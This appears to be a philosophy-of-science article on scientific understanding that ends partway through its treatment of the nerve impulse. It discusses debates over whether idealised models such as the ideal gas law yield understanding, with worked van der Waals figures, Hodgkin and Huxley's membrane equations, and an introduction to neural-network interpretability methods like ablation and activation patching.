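# Scientific Understanding: Idealised Explanations and Rival Accounts of One System

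## What it means to understand a system scientifically

Scientific understanding goes beyond knowing that something is so to grasping how or why it is so, including how its parts depend on one another. Philosophers of science largely avoided the topic for much of the twentieth century, partly because Carl Hempel, a leading theorist of explanation, associated understanding with a subjective feeling of no longer being puzzled. They returned to it towards the end of the century, and much of the work since then concerns a puzzle about scientific models.

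A model that omits most of the facts about a system, and misstates some of the others, may give more understanding than a complete list of those facts. Nobody could tell why a tyre hardens on a hot day by reading a table of the position and speed of every air molecule inside it. A physicist who treats the molecules as points that exert no forces on one another can explain the hardening in a few lines, although no such molecules exist. Similarly, engineers can read every number inside an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, and still be unable to explain how it arrives at its outputs.

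### Knowledge and understanding

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook. The student knows a lot but seems to understand little. Part of the difference is that a person can know a single fact in isolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that a person can know that it is raining by opening their eyes, with no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. But to understand why a cup of coffee spilled, they have to connect the spill with something else, such as a knee that knocked the table.

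One old account of this connection appeals to causes. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, traces to Aristotle the view that someone who knows that an eclipse occurred comes to understand why it occurred by learning its cause. The philosopher Bradford Skow objects that someone may know that a strip of litmus paper turned red because it touched acid without understanding why it turned red, since they have no idea how acid does this. Grimm has replied that such a demand would rule out most everyday understanding: cooks understand why their eyes water over an onion without knowing any of the chemistry. It seems best to treat understanding as a matter of degree, with knowledge of the cause alone near the bottom.

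A person with a deeper understanding of a system can work out more about it. Mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how a change in one part will affect the others. Kareem Khalifa sees nothing remarkable in these abilities. He argues that scientists use them whenever they test one explanation against another, and that understanding amounts to knowing a correct explanation. On either view, feeling that one understands something is little proof of understanding it. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken.

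Philosophers also distinguish understanding why something happens from understanding a whole subject, which they call objectual understanding. A homeowner may understand why the house burned down while knowing almost nothing about combustion, and an engineer might understand why a network gave one particular answer without understanding the network. Khalifa (2013), in *Is understanding explanatory or objectual?*, doubts that the distinction is fundamental and proposes a way of reducing the understanding of a subject to the understanding of explanations. The distinction still matters for how much truth understanding requires. Most authors agree that people who blame an arsonist for a fire caused by faulty wiring don't understand why the house burned down, but understanding a whole subject seems to leave more room for error.

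### Three positions on truth

Factivism is the view that the content of understanding must be true. Taken strictly, it implies that an expert with a single false belief about a minor part of a subject does not understand that subject. Quasi-factivists require only that the central content be true and allow falsehoods at the periphery. Jonathan Kvanvig is their best-known defender. Non-factivists also allow falsehoods in the central content. Elgin (2023), in *An Anatomy of Understanding*, takes the non-factivist position on the understanding of whole subjects, arguing that scientists use models and distortions to understand them.

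In one of Elgin's earlier examples, a second-grader believes that humans descended from apes. Elgin counts this belief as false because the ancestor humans share with the other great apes was not, strictly speaking, an ape. Biologists do usually class that ancestor as an ape, but the example still works if the child means present-day apes, such as chimpanzees. Because the belief is both false and central to the child's idea of human evolution, factivists and quasi-factivists must deny that the child understands human evolution, while Elgin grants the child some understanding. A quasi-factivist could also grant some understanding if the child were wrong only about the age of one fossil.

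Quasi-factivists have no agreed account of what makes a belief central. In *Non-Factive Understanding*, Doyle, Egan and colleagues avoid this difficulty by asking what would happen if someone gave up the falsehood or replaced it with a more accurate statement. In their version, quasi-factivists hold that this would always improve the understanding, and non-factivists hold that sometimes it would not. Quasi-factivists can then accept that the child's belief about apes provides some understanding, because a more accurate belief would provide more, which Kvanvig's version does not allow. Most of the arguments about truth have taken place in the debate over the ideal gas law, and Doyle and colleagues know of no philosopher in that debate who defends strict factivism.

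### Abstraction, approximation and idealisation

A street map shows most of the ways a simplified account can depart from the full facts. Abstraction is omitting a detail without saying anything false about it, as when the mapmaker leaves out parked cars and trees. Approximation is offering an inexact description as close to the truth, as when she prints the length of a street as 800 metres and a surveyor would measure 812. Idealisation is deliberately misstating something, as when she draws a winding lane as a straight line to make the junctions easier to read.

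Norton, a philosopher of physics, distinguishes approximation from idealisation differently. In *Approximation and Idealization* (2012), he reserves "idealisation" for cases where the scientist introduces a second system, real or imaginary, whose properties describe the target inexactly. The straight line on the map is then an idealisation only if the mapmaker has in mind an imaginary town where the lane really is straight. If she means only that the real lane is roughly straight, she has made an approximation. The distinction can matter in physics because when theorists take some quantity to infinity, the resulting system may have strange or even inconsistent properties, in which case they have an approximation but no idealisation.

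Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, uses "idealisation" more broadly, for any assumption that scientists make without regard for whether it is true. She also separates the assumption from the model that contains it. The assumption that a gas consists of non-interacting point particles is an idealisation, while the ideal gas law, which scientists obtain with its help, is an idealised representation. Few dispute that idealised representations are useful for understanding, but there is more disagreement about whether the false assumptions themselves contribute anything.

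The boundary between idealisation and abstraction is also less firm than the map example suggests. If the mapmaker adds a note saying that the shapes of the lanes mean nothing, the map now omits those shapes rather than misstating them, even though the drawing is unchanged. So the classification depends partly on what the maker asserts and how users are supposed to read the result. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, remarks that philosophers agree that idealisation and abstraction are important but agree much less on what they are.

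### Complete explanations and rival ones

In *Probability, explanation, and information*, Railton (1981) called a complete explanation an ideal explanatory text. The text for a house fire would trace every cause that led to it, including the heat in the cable, the oxygen in the wall and the electrician's visit years before, and would set out the laws at work with their derivations. Nobody has written such a text or needs to. An investigator who answers "faulty wiring" gives a piece of it, and on Railton's account this is enough to explain the fire, because the listener learns something about what the whole text contains.

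Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, describe how Wesley Salmon used Railton's idea against those who say that explanation depends only on the interests of whoever is asking. Salmon objected that they had no room for objective relations of relevance. An insurer and a fire officer can want different passages of Railton's text, but neither decides what the passages contain. An astrologer's account of the fire is not in the text, even if it satisfies the owner. It is harder to say where a physicist's treatment of molecules as points belongs, since the text contains only truths. Railton's idea also does not by itself determine how much of the text a good explanation should give, which biologists and philosophers have argued over in the case of the nerve impulse.

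Two accounts are rivals when they concern the same system, answer the same question and contradict each other. One investigator may blame a house fire on faulty wiring and another may blame it on lightning. Their accounts are rivals if each means that the other's cause played no part. Otherwise both could be right, since lightning can strike a badly wired house.

Many disagreements are only apparent. One report may give the temperature of the fire in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. With whole physical theories, it can take a lot of mathematics to establish whether the difference is one of wording. Accounts may also differ in how much detail they give, as "faulty wiring" and "the insulation on the kitchen cable had worn through" do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from biology. A neuroscientist can treat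 the firing of a nerve cell as a single step in a larger mechanism, or can explain the firing by the channels that open and close in the cell's membrane. These accounts don't compete, because the second describes a part of the larger mechanism.

In other cases, the explanations answer different questions. Potochnik imagines a can of hairspray in a car on a hot day. The ideal gas law explains why the pressure rises as the sealed can warms, and the greenhouse effect explains why the can warms. Visible light enters through the car's windows more easily than the infrared light given off by the objects inside can leave. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Michael Strevens and Potochnik, who appear to disagree about idealisation, may be explaining different things: Strevens the fact that a gas expanded, and Potochnik the behaviour of a particular gas in its container.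 Potochnik would not accept that this resolves all such disagreements, because she believes that even one precisely stated fact can have several explanations.

Idealised models complicate the test for rivalry, because two of them may contradict each other in assumptions that none of their users believe. Potochnik reports that this happens regularly. Before calling such models rivals, one has to know which parts of each model its users claim are true.

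### Neural networks

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple steps. Its basic unit, the neuron, only loosely resembles a nerve cell. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. In symbols, a neuron with two inputs computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). A common choice for f replaces negative totals with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next.

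During training, an automatic procedure runs a large network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. The weights normally stay fixed afterwards, but the activations, which are the numbers the neurons output, change with every input.

A very small network can detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. Each input is 1 if its switch is on and 0 if it is off. Neuron A adds the two inputs. Neuron B adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is A minus twice B.

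| Switches | A | B | Output | Output with B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The last column shows an ablation, in which researchers remove or overwrite a component's activity and see what changes. Setting B to zero makes the output wrong only when both switches are on, which suggests that B cancels A in that case. Some researchers instead overwrite the component with its average activity. B's average over the four rows is 0.25, and using that value lowers the output for a single switch from 1 to 0.5, so the choice of replacement affects what researchers would conclude from the experiment.

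In activation patching, researchers replace a component's activity with its activity on another input. Suppose the network runs with one switch on, and a researcher sets B to the value it takes when both are on. The output becomes 1 − 2 = −1, which the network doesn't produce for any setting of the switches. If she also copies A, the output is 0, which is correct for two switches. B affects the output, but it carries only part of the difference between the two inputs, and changing it alone puts the network into a state it would not otherwise reach.

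A different network could do the same job by adding the outputs of two neurons, one that responds only when the left switch alone is on and another that responds only when the right switch alone is on. The two networks' outputs would match in all four rows, but their inner workings would differ, so success at a task does not reveal how a network performs it. Williams and colleagues cite the possibility of such differences as a common motive for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network produces its outputs by identifying its internal parts and their causal roles.

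Language models also contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of activations for each. For a given token, an attention head computes a score for that token and each earlier one, then adds in a mixture of information from those positions, giving the most weight to those with the highest scores. A head might, for example, copy a name from the start of a sentence to the place where the model has to predict it again. Each layer has many heads working in parallel.

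Researchers describe all these components and their connections as a computation graph. A circuit is a part of the graph that someone claims produces a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Much of the evidence for such claims comes from ablation and patching, and researchers disagree about how far this evidence can settle the choice between competing circuits.

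Researchers use the word "feature" in two senses. It can mean a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture or the positive sentiment of a review, or the internal activity that represents that property. Williams and colleagues recommend the philosophers' terms "content" for the property and "vehicle" for the activity. These terms let researchers ask separately what a network represents and which part of it does the representing.

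Early work on image classifiers suggested that a single neuron might represent a single property, such as red or a vertical edge. Many researchers now suspect that larger networks store features in superposition, spread across many neurons. If one treats the activations of a layer as the coordinates of a point, each feature corresponds to a direction in that space, usually one that involves many neurons. A space of a thousand dimensions has only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore represent more properties than it has neurons, though they interfere with one another somewhat.

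This makes neural networks an unusual object for science. A biologist can usually measure only a few things at a time in a living cell, and may have to kill the cell to do it. Someone with a network's files can read every weight, record every activation, rerun the same input and alter any component. For any single output, they could print every multiplication and addition that led to it, which is about as close to one of Railton's texts as anyone is likely to get. The printout for a large language model would be hard to understand partly because it would run to billions of steps. Williams and colleagues also observe that a network's obvious units, such as its neurons, weights and attention heads, often do not match any clear function. To understand the computation, researchers have to regroup those units into parts that do have functions, and the list of weights does not specify how.

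## The ideal gas law: whether a false model gives understanding

A gas, like a large network, has too many parts for anyone to follow one by one, but physicists have known since the nineteenth century how to derive its behaviour from that of its molecules. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P of a gas to its volume V, its temperature T, the number of moles n (a measure of how many molecules it contains) and a constant R. Chemists pieced the law together from measurements, and physicists later derived it from a model in which the molecules are points that exert no forces on one another. Philosophers disagree about whether the model's falsehoods contribute to the understanding it gives of a real gas, or whether only its truths do.

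### Deriving the law from point molecules

The simplest derivation treats pressure as the effect of molecules hitting the walls of a container. Suppose N molecules of mass m move around in a cubic box with sides of length L. A molecule that approaches the right-hand wall at speed u bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mu. It crosses the box and returns after a time 2L/u. Dividing the change in momentum by the time between hits gives the molecule's average force on the wall, mu²/L.

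All N molecules together exert a force of Nm⟨u²⟩/L, where angle brackets mark an average over the molecules. Dividing this force by the wall's area, L², gives the pressure, P = Nm⟨u²⟩/V. Since the molecules favour no direction, ⟨u²⟩, which covers only motion towards and away from this wall, is a third of their average squared speed ⟨v²⟩, so PV = Nm⟨v²⟩/3. In a gas at temperature T, the molecules' average energy of motion, m⟨v²⟩/2, equals 3kT/2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Substituting this gives PV = NkT, which is the same as PV = nRT because Nk = nR.

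Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, separates the true assumptions in this kind of derivation from the false ones. Gas molecules do hit the walls, and their impacts do produce the pressure. But real molecules take up room, attract one another at a distance and repel one another when they touch. The derivation also has molecules crossing the box without colliding, whereas a molecule in ordinary air typically travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions. The assumption of perfect bounces is false too, since a real molecule may leave the wall faster or slower than it arrived, though the gains and losses balance when the wall and the gas are equally warm. The assumption that every molecule has the same mass is false of air, which is a mixture, but this doesn't affect the result because the mass drops out.

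Doyle and colleagues go further and call the assumption of no interactions inconsistent, because molecules must interact a little for a gas to reach a definite temperature and pressure. That may be too strong, since molecules could also exchange energy via the walls.

### Carbon dioxide at two volumes

In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals proposed an equation that corrects the two main falsehoods:

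(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant b represents the volume that the molecules take up, and a represents the strength of their attraction. For carbon dioxide, b is about 0.0427 L/mol and a is about 3.64 bar·L²/mol². Solving for the pressure gives P = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V², which makes it easy to see how each correction affects one mole at 300 K.

| Pressure of one mole of CO₂ at 300 K | In 1 litre | In 25 litres |
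|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas law | 24.9 bar | 0.998 bar |
| Corrected for molecular size only | 26.1 bar | 0.999 bar |
| Corrected for size and attraction (van der Waals) | 22.4 bar | 0.994 bar |

In one litre, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 11% higher than van der Waals's equation does. Correcting only for the size of the molecules raises the pressure further, because molecules with less room to move hit the walls more often. Correcting for the attraction between molecules lowers it by a larger amount, because the attraction holds them back from the walls. In 25 litres, roughly the volume of a mole of gas at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, the two equations differ by only 0.4%. The molecules are then about three times as far apart, and the attraction term, which is proportional to the square of the density, is 625 times smaller.

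Van der Waals's equation is also idealised, since it treats the molecules as hard spheres and spreads their attraction evenly through the gas. Physicists can do better with the virial expansion, PV/nRT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …, where V is now the volume of one mole. B accounts for the forces between pairs of molecules, C for those among triplets, and so on. Van der Waals's constants give a first correction, B/V, of about −0.10 for one mole of carbon dioxide in one litre and −0.004 in 25 litres.

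### What the model shows about a real gas

Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, calls a falsehood felicitous when its inaccuracy gives access to something that an accurate description would obscure. She explains how this happens by comparing models to samples. A paint card is a sample of both colour and cardboard, but decorators know to attend to the colour. The gas model likewise exemplifies, or displays, the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, and leaves out attraction between molecules. If its results hold for a real gas, as they nearly do for carbon dioxide in 25 litres, a physicist has reason to conclude that attraction is negligible at that level of precision.

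Elgin argues against using the virial expansion for every gas and ignoring the terms that don't matter. She cites the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should not give more information than the occasion needs. An audience that hears about the coefficients B, C and D will wonder why they were mentioned. She thinks the rule also applies to understanding, because surplus detail makes it harder to grasp how the relevant factors relate.

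Nawar answers that a speaker can add that the later terms make no difference here. He also argues that what an utterance suggests to an audience has no bearing on what a physicist has grasped. These replies address the point about conversation, but not the psychological claim that people who work through the longer equation are more likely to miss the pattern. Neither side offers evidence about that claim.

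Strevens argues that the falsehoods do no harm because a physicist who sets the forces between molecules to zero is in effect asserting that they make no difference. Ross (2021), in *The Truth About Better Understanding?*, quotes him as saying that an idealising explanation "correctly represents certain actual factors as not making a difference". In this case, the physicist is explaining why a gas approximately obeys Boyle's law, the part of the ideal gas law that relates pressure to volume. The gas would do so with or without the forces, so the false statement that there are none conveys the truth that they are irrelevant to the explanation.

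It is unclear whether this makes Strevens a factivist. Ross lists him among those sympathetic to strict factivism. Doyle and colleagues count him as a non-factivist because he holds that idealised explanations are no worse than those containing only truths about difference-makers, and are sometimes better. They reconcile the two readings by distinguishing belief from acceptance. Accepting a statement means using it as a premise for some purpose, which can be reasonable even for someone who knows it is false. A physicist may accept, for the derivation, that the molecules don't interact, while believing only that their interactions make no difference.

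### The charge that philosophers misread the physics

Moti Mizrahi defends quasi-factivism by arguing that the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, is a partial but true description of certain gases under specified conditions, such as low pressure. Van der Waals's equation gives better understanding because it covers a wider range of conditions and explains where the simpler law goes wrong.

Doyle and colleagues reply that this defends the ideal gas law, when the falsehoods about points and forces belong to its derivation. The law relates quantities that a chemist could measure without any opinion about what gases consist of, and it does not refer to molecules. Elgin encouraged confusion about this in earlier writings by attributing the falsehoods to the law. Doyle and colleagues therefore treat the law as the object of understanding (what is understood) and the molecular assumptions as its basis (what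 provides the understanding). Even if Mizrahi is right that the law is true within limits, the falsehoods in that basis would still need explaining.

The distinction is useful, but most people who use the law want to understand a gas. Someone who wonders why a tyre hardens on a hot day uses the law as part of the basis for understanding it, so the law's accuracy matters.

Their own derivation, from statistical mechanics, uses the main false assumption in only one step. It starts from the partition function Z, a sum over all the states the gas could be in, each weighted by e^(−E/kT), where E is the state's energy. The next step assumes, falsely, that the molecules don't interact. Each of the N molecules can then be anywhere in the volume V, wherever the others are, so Z is proportional to Vᴺ. The pressure is kT times the rate at which ln Z changes with volume. Since ln Z is N ln V plus terms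 that don't involve V, the result is P = NkT/V, the ideal gas law again.

They then apply their test of whether understanding would improve without the falsehood. A physicist who simply dropped it would be stuck at the first step with a sum nobody could evaluate. The more serious proposal is to replace the falsehood by deriving the law from the virial expansion, whose correction terms become negligible in a thin gas.

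Doyle and colleagues compare the two derivations on four criteria. The idealised derivation makes the calculation easier and shows more clearly that the forces are irrelevant, while the virial derivation shows more clearly why they are. Both explain the law. Physicists could build new models from either, though in practice they began with the idealised ones. Doyle and colleagues call the result mixed, if not slightly favourable to non-factivism, and a tie is enough for their argument. A quasi-factivist who cares most about why the forces drop out could conclude that the comparison favours quasi-factivism.

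Doyle and colleagues also argue that the virial derivation only exchanges one idealisation for another, because it requires the physicist to let the volume and the number of molecules grow to infinity while keeping their ratio fixed. They seem to confuse this limit with the low-density limit. The correction terms depend on density, so a larger gas at the same density has corrections of the same size. The corrections shrink as the gas thins out, and nobody has to continue this to infinity. In 25 litres the correction is already about 0.4%, small enough for most purposes. The argument might be repairable, because physicists often do take the number of molecules to infinity when they derive the virial expansion itself. Doyle and colleagues acknowledge that Norton would deny that this limit is an idealisation.

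Their most surprising example is liquid helium. Treating it as a gas of non-interacting quantum particles predicts a transition a little above 3 K, and helium does become a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction, at 2.17 K. They regard this as an important prediction that a more accurate model would not deliver. But on the standard theory, particles that did not interact would condense into a single quantum state without becoming superfluid, and computer simulations that include the forces between helium atoms do reproduce the transition.

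The word "because" raises another difficulty. It makes no sense to say that a house burned down because of faulty wiring and that the wiring was fine. It seems to make no more sense to say that a gas obeys the law because its molecules don't interact, when they do. Doyle and colleagues suggest that scientists use "because" differently from other people, and cite some experimental evidence. But a physicist, if pressed, would more likely say that the gas obeys the law because its molecules hit the walls and barely affect one another. Some factivists think the physicist understands only this second, true statement.

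### Keeping the truths without the falsehoods

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that the false parts of a model contribute only convenience. They grant that assuming no forces between gas molecules simplifies the calculation and makes it easier to notice that the forces are irrelevant. But they point out that the virial expansion leads to the same conclusion without the assumption, though with more work. They also argue that the assumption is informative only because this more accurate derivation agrees with it. If the forces had not dropped out of that derivation, the ideal model would have wrongly implied that they were irrelevant.

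To the objection that noticing what matters is part of understanding, Sullivan and Khalifa reply that prejudices and illusions can be just as noticeable as facts, so being noticeable has no value for knowledge in itself. They also argue that a falsehood doesn't gain such value merely by helping someone reach a truth. They imagine people who can see that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by pretending that the molecules are a community that has banished Einstein. The pretence works for these people, but it would be odd to call it a contribution to the physics of gases. Sullivan and Khalifa suspect that philosophers who think falsehoods give understanding have confused how easily people can follow a model with how well it lets them understand the world.

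In *Scientific understanding and felicitous legitimate falsehoods*, Lawler (2019) gives the falsehoods a larger role but still excludes them from the content of understanding. On her "extraction view", scientists extract truths from a false model, and only these truths are part of what they understand. The falsehoods make the understanding possible, and may even be valuable for being exactly the falsehoods they are. Collin Rice defends a similar position, which he calls understanding realism, arguing that a thoroughly inaccurate model can still give scientists true information about how a phenomenon would change under different conditions.

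A factivist can keep the derivation too. Jones observes in *Don't Blame the Idealizations* that the ideal gas law is exactly true of point masses that move at random, don't interact and collide with perfect elasticity. So a physicist who follows the derivation learns the true conditional that if a gas were made of such molecules, it would obey the law. To apply this to carbon dioxide, she needs only the further truth that carbon dioxide is close enough to the imaginary gas.

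John Greco, another defender of quasi-factivism, compares this kind of closeness to saying that it is three o'clock when it is 3:01. Doyle and colleagues reply that nothing about molecules corresponds to the extra minute, because it isn't true that only a few of them interact. But van der Waals's constants do provide a measure of how much the molecules interact. In 25 litres of carbon dioxide at 300 K, the energy of attraction is about 0.4% of the molecules' energy of motion, and in one litre it is about 10%. A factivist could replace "the molecules don't interact" with a statement of this kind.

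Nawar thinks a true claim can always replace the false one. Instead of claiming that molecules have no size, a physicist can grasp that their size is irrelevant under certain conditions. Nawar adds that someone who knows the law is approximate understands more than someone who thinks it is exact. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't refute Elgin, because the scientists in her account already know that their models are false. It shows that some truth is part of the content of understanding, but leaves open whether the falsehood is too.

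### Causal patterns and the burden of proof

Potochnik holds that people understand a phenomenon by grasping a causal pattern in it. A causal pattern is a regular way in which changing one thing changes another, within some range and with exceptions. The ideal gas law describes a pattern shared by gases whose molecules differ in size and attraction. Van der Waals's equation needs a different pair of constants for each gas, so it is less useful to someone who wants to know what gases have in common. Her view also allows for knowledge of the pattern. A person can understand why the pressure in a balloon doubled when its volume halved without knowing that PV = nRT holds exactly in the balloon, which it does not.

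Potochnik argues in *Abandoning Veritism* that the burden of proof in this debate is on the wrong side. Veritism is her term for the view that explanations must consist of truths or approximate truths. Philosophers have treated it as the obvious position, to be given up only under pressure. Given how scientists work, she thinks it more plausible that their explanations regularly fall short of complete truth. Veritists should therefore have to show why it is worth playing down what the falsehoods contribute. In her view, the assumption that molecules don't interact has content of its own. By representing a gas as simpler than it is, the physicist conveys that it falls within the range of the pattern the ideal gas law describes.

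Potochnik argues partly from the fact that scientists keep using idealised explanations after more accurate ones become available. Veritism seems to imply that they should move on. But Sullivan and Khalifa allow that scientists might keep an idealisation for ever because it is convenient, so the habit alone does not show whether Potochnik or the veritist is right. Potochnik also points out that scientists often hold several accounts of one phenomenon, and that their interests influence what they simplify. A veritist could reply that different people want different truths. This explains the variety, but not why so many of the accounts contain false assumptions.

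The sides may also be closer than their labels suggest. Elgin holds that a falsehood can contribute to understanding only if it is "true enough" for its purpose. According to Ross, the philosopher Soazig Le Bihan argues that this makes Elgin a veritist too, because Elgin's standard is still partial truth. Potochnik agrees that explanations must meet some standard of accuracy, but denies that every assumption in them must.

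### Where molecular forces matter

All these views have similar implications for a thin gas, so one mole of carbon dioxide in one litre is a better test. By van der Waals's equation, warming it from 300 to 330 K raises the pressure by about 12%, compared with 10% by the ideal gas law. Strevens can still say that the forces between molecules make no difference to why the pressure rises at all, since it would rise without them. But attraction between the molecules is the main reason the pressure at 300 K is 22.4 bar rather than the 24.9 bar given by the ideal gas law. The ideal model marks this attraction as irrelevant when it does make a difference, so on Strevens's account the model fails to explain the 22.4 bar reading.

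Elgin can agree, since she holds that a model may be adequate for one purpose and not for another. She also suggests thinking of real gases as ideal gases with distortions, which makes the missing 2.5 bar useful as a measure of the distortion. Mizrahi would say that the gas is outside the conditions under which the law is true, and would turn to van der Waals's equation. That equation also rests on falsehoods, so the same argument over the basis applies to it.

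Potochnik accepts the most idealisation. She thinks scientists can idealise even difference-makers if these are incidental to the pattern they are interested in, and she applies this to gases whose pressure departs "some, but not too much" from the ideal value because of molecular forces. On van der Waals's figures, squeezing the carbon dioxide from two litres into one multiplies its pressure by about 1.89, whereas the ideal gas law predicts doubling. Most of the increase follows the ideal pattern, so it seems fair to explain it by the halved volume even though the forces altered the result. She doesn't specify how much departure is too much, and the answer presumably depends on who is asking.

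The case supports Sullivan and Khalifa on one point, because nothing in the ideal model shows that it works in 25 litres but is misleading in one litre. Physicists have to learn this from measurements or a better theory. A similar problem arises for Lawler's view, because someone who extracts "the forces don't matter" from the model needs a way of knowing when that is true.

A correct prediction does not always show that the factors a model leaves out are negligible. At 1,000 K and one litre, the ideal gas law gives 83.1 bar and van der Waals's equation gives 83.2. The results are close because the attraction between molecules lowers the pressure by about 3.6 bar and their size raises it by about 3.7, so the two errors in the ideal model almost exactly cancel. Applying Elgin's rule here would wrongly suggest that the forces are negligible. Real carbon dioxide shows the same cancellation at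 a lower temperature. Anyone who infers from a successful prediction that a factor is irrelevant has to check that another falsehood has not compensated for it. This applies to Strevens's and Lawler's accounts as much as to Elgin's.

The ideal model is no help with some questions, such as why a gas liquefies. Carbon dioxide compressed at 300 K starts to turn into a liquid at about 67 bar, but points that exert no forces would not liquefy at any pressure. No party to the debate claims that the model explains liquefaction, and those who defend its false assumptions do so only where the forces can be ignored.

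### False theories that improved understanding

A physicist who uses the ideal gas model knows that it is false, but Elgin's second argument against factivism concerns people who believe falsehoods. In her example, a child who thinks that humans descended from apes understands evolution better than one who thinks they descended from butterflies. Similarly, astronomers understood the heavens better as they moved from Copernicus's circular orbits to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's account of gravity, although Elgin counts all three theories as false. Strevens's approach is of little use here, because the explanations depend on the false claims.

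Ross adds a harder case for factivists. Earth-centred astronomy was arguably an improvement on myths in which gods move the planets, yet the claim that the sun circles a stationary earth is not even approximately true. He still defends strict factivism, arguing that people who learn a falsehood often learn truths along with it. His example is a man from Espoo who tells a London bartender that he comes from Helsinki, the much better-known city next door. The bartender correctly concludes that his customer is Finnish and used to cold winters, and would have learned less from the accurate answer. Similarly, the child who learns that humans came from apes also learns that humans have non-human ancestors and changed gradually over time. Ross attributes all of the improvement to these truths.

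Ross supports this with two comparisons. In the first, two children both believe humans descended from apes, but one thinks the change was gradual and the other thinks it happened overnight. The child who thinks it was gradual understands evolution better, although both hold the same false belief. In the second, two children already believe all the relevant truths, and one is then told that humans descended from apes but draws no new true conclusions from it. Ross sees no reason to think this child now understands more.

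The second comparison is less decisive because it removes anything the false belief might have contributed. Elgin could say that the belief connected the truths, which would otherwise be a list. In the child's case, though, a true belief could also connect them, such as the belief that humans and other living apes share ancestors.

Ross's treatment of astronomy is weaker. He supposes early astronomers learned that many celestial bodies have regular orbits, that these bodies move according to mechanistic laws, and that divine will does not move them. Only the first fits the history well. Aristotle's universe had the earth at its centre and divine movers for the heavens. Learning about the regular orbits might alone explain some improvement, but Ross claims the astronomers learned more than that.

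### Disagreements about science and about content

Some of these disputes concern facts. Physicists can work out whether the virial derivation needs an infinite limit and what a model of non-interacting helium predicts. Psychologists could test whether students see the behaviour that gases share more easily with the short equation than with the long one. Historians can find out what astronomers who used earth-centred models believed.

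Khalifa wrote about the same derivation of the gas law with two groups of co-authors. With Doyle, he argued that its false assumption gives understanding, partly through ease of calculation and salience. With Sullivan, he argued that ease of calculation and salience are mere conveniences. Sullivan and Khalifa state in a footnote that he now rejects his earlier assumption about their value for knowledge, but his view of how gases behave did not change.

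He had changed his mind about which benefits to credit to understanding, and the factivity debate depends on a similar choice. Everyone in the debate can agree that the physicist accepts, for the derivation, that the molecules have no size and exert no forces, but believes neither. A factivist can describe her understanding without mentioning a falsehood if its content is only what she believes. If the content also includes what she accepts in order to reason about the gas, some of it is false. No measurement of the carbon dioxide would decide between these two uses of "content".

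## The nerve impulse: how much detail an explanation needs

Unlike the ideal gas model, which describes molecules falsely, the standard model of the nerve impulse barely describes the molecules responsible, because nobody knew what they were when the British physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published it in 1952. It predicted the impulse accurately enough to win them a share of the 1963 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. Philosophers still disagree about whether it explained the impulse or only described it, and the case has become a test of how much detail an explanation needs.

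### The membrane as a circuit

A nerve impulse is a brief spike in the voltage across the membrane of a nerve fibre. At rest, the inside of the fibre is 60 to 70 millivolts (mV) negative relative to the outside. During an impulse the voltage rises to about +35 mV and drops back within a few thousandths of a second. Hodgkin and Huxley studied the giant axon of the squid, which is wide enough to hold an electrode. They used a voltage clamp, a device that keeps the voltage at a chosen level and measures the current needed to hold it there.

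Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, treated a patch of membrane as an electrical circuit. The total current through it is

I = C dV/dt + g_K(V − V_K) + g_Na(V − V_Na) + g_L(V − V_L)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor. The others are the currents carried by potassium, sodium and a small leak of other ions. Each is a conductance g, which measures how easily the ions cross, multiplied by the voltage driving them. V_K is the voltage at which potassium would have no net tendency to move in or out, and V_Na and V_L are the equivalents for sodium and the leak.

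Sodium is more concentrated outside the fibre and potassium inside it. When a stimulus raises the voltage past a threshold, the sodium conductance increases and sodium flows in. Its positive charge raises the voltage further, which increases the sodium conductance even more. Then the sodium conductance falls, the potassium conductance rises, and potassium flows out until the voltage is back where it started. Hodgkin and Huxley used their equations to calculate the shape, height and threshold of the impulse. They also calculated that it should travel at 18.8 metres per second, and they measured 21.2 in the real axon.

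### Fitting the potassium conductance

To calculate anything, they needed formulas for how the conductances change. For potassium they used g_K = 36n⁴, in millisiemens per square centimetre (mS/cm²). The gating variable n lies between 0 and 1 and changes at the rate dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn, where α and β depend on the voltage.

| | n | n⁴ | Potassium conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 0.32 | 0.0105 | 0.38 mS/cm² |
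| Late in an impulse | 0.75 | 0.316 | 11.4 mS/cm² |

So n increases by a factor of 2.3 and the conductance by a factor of 30.

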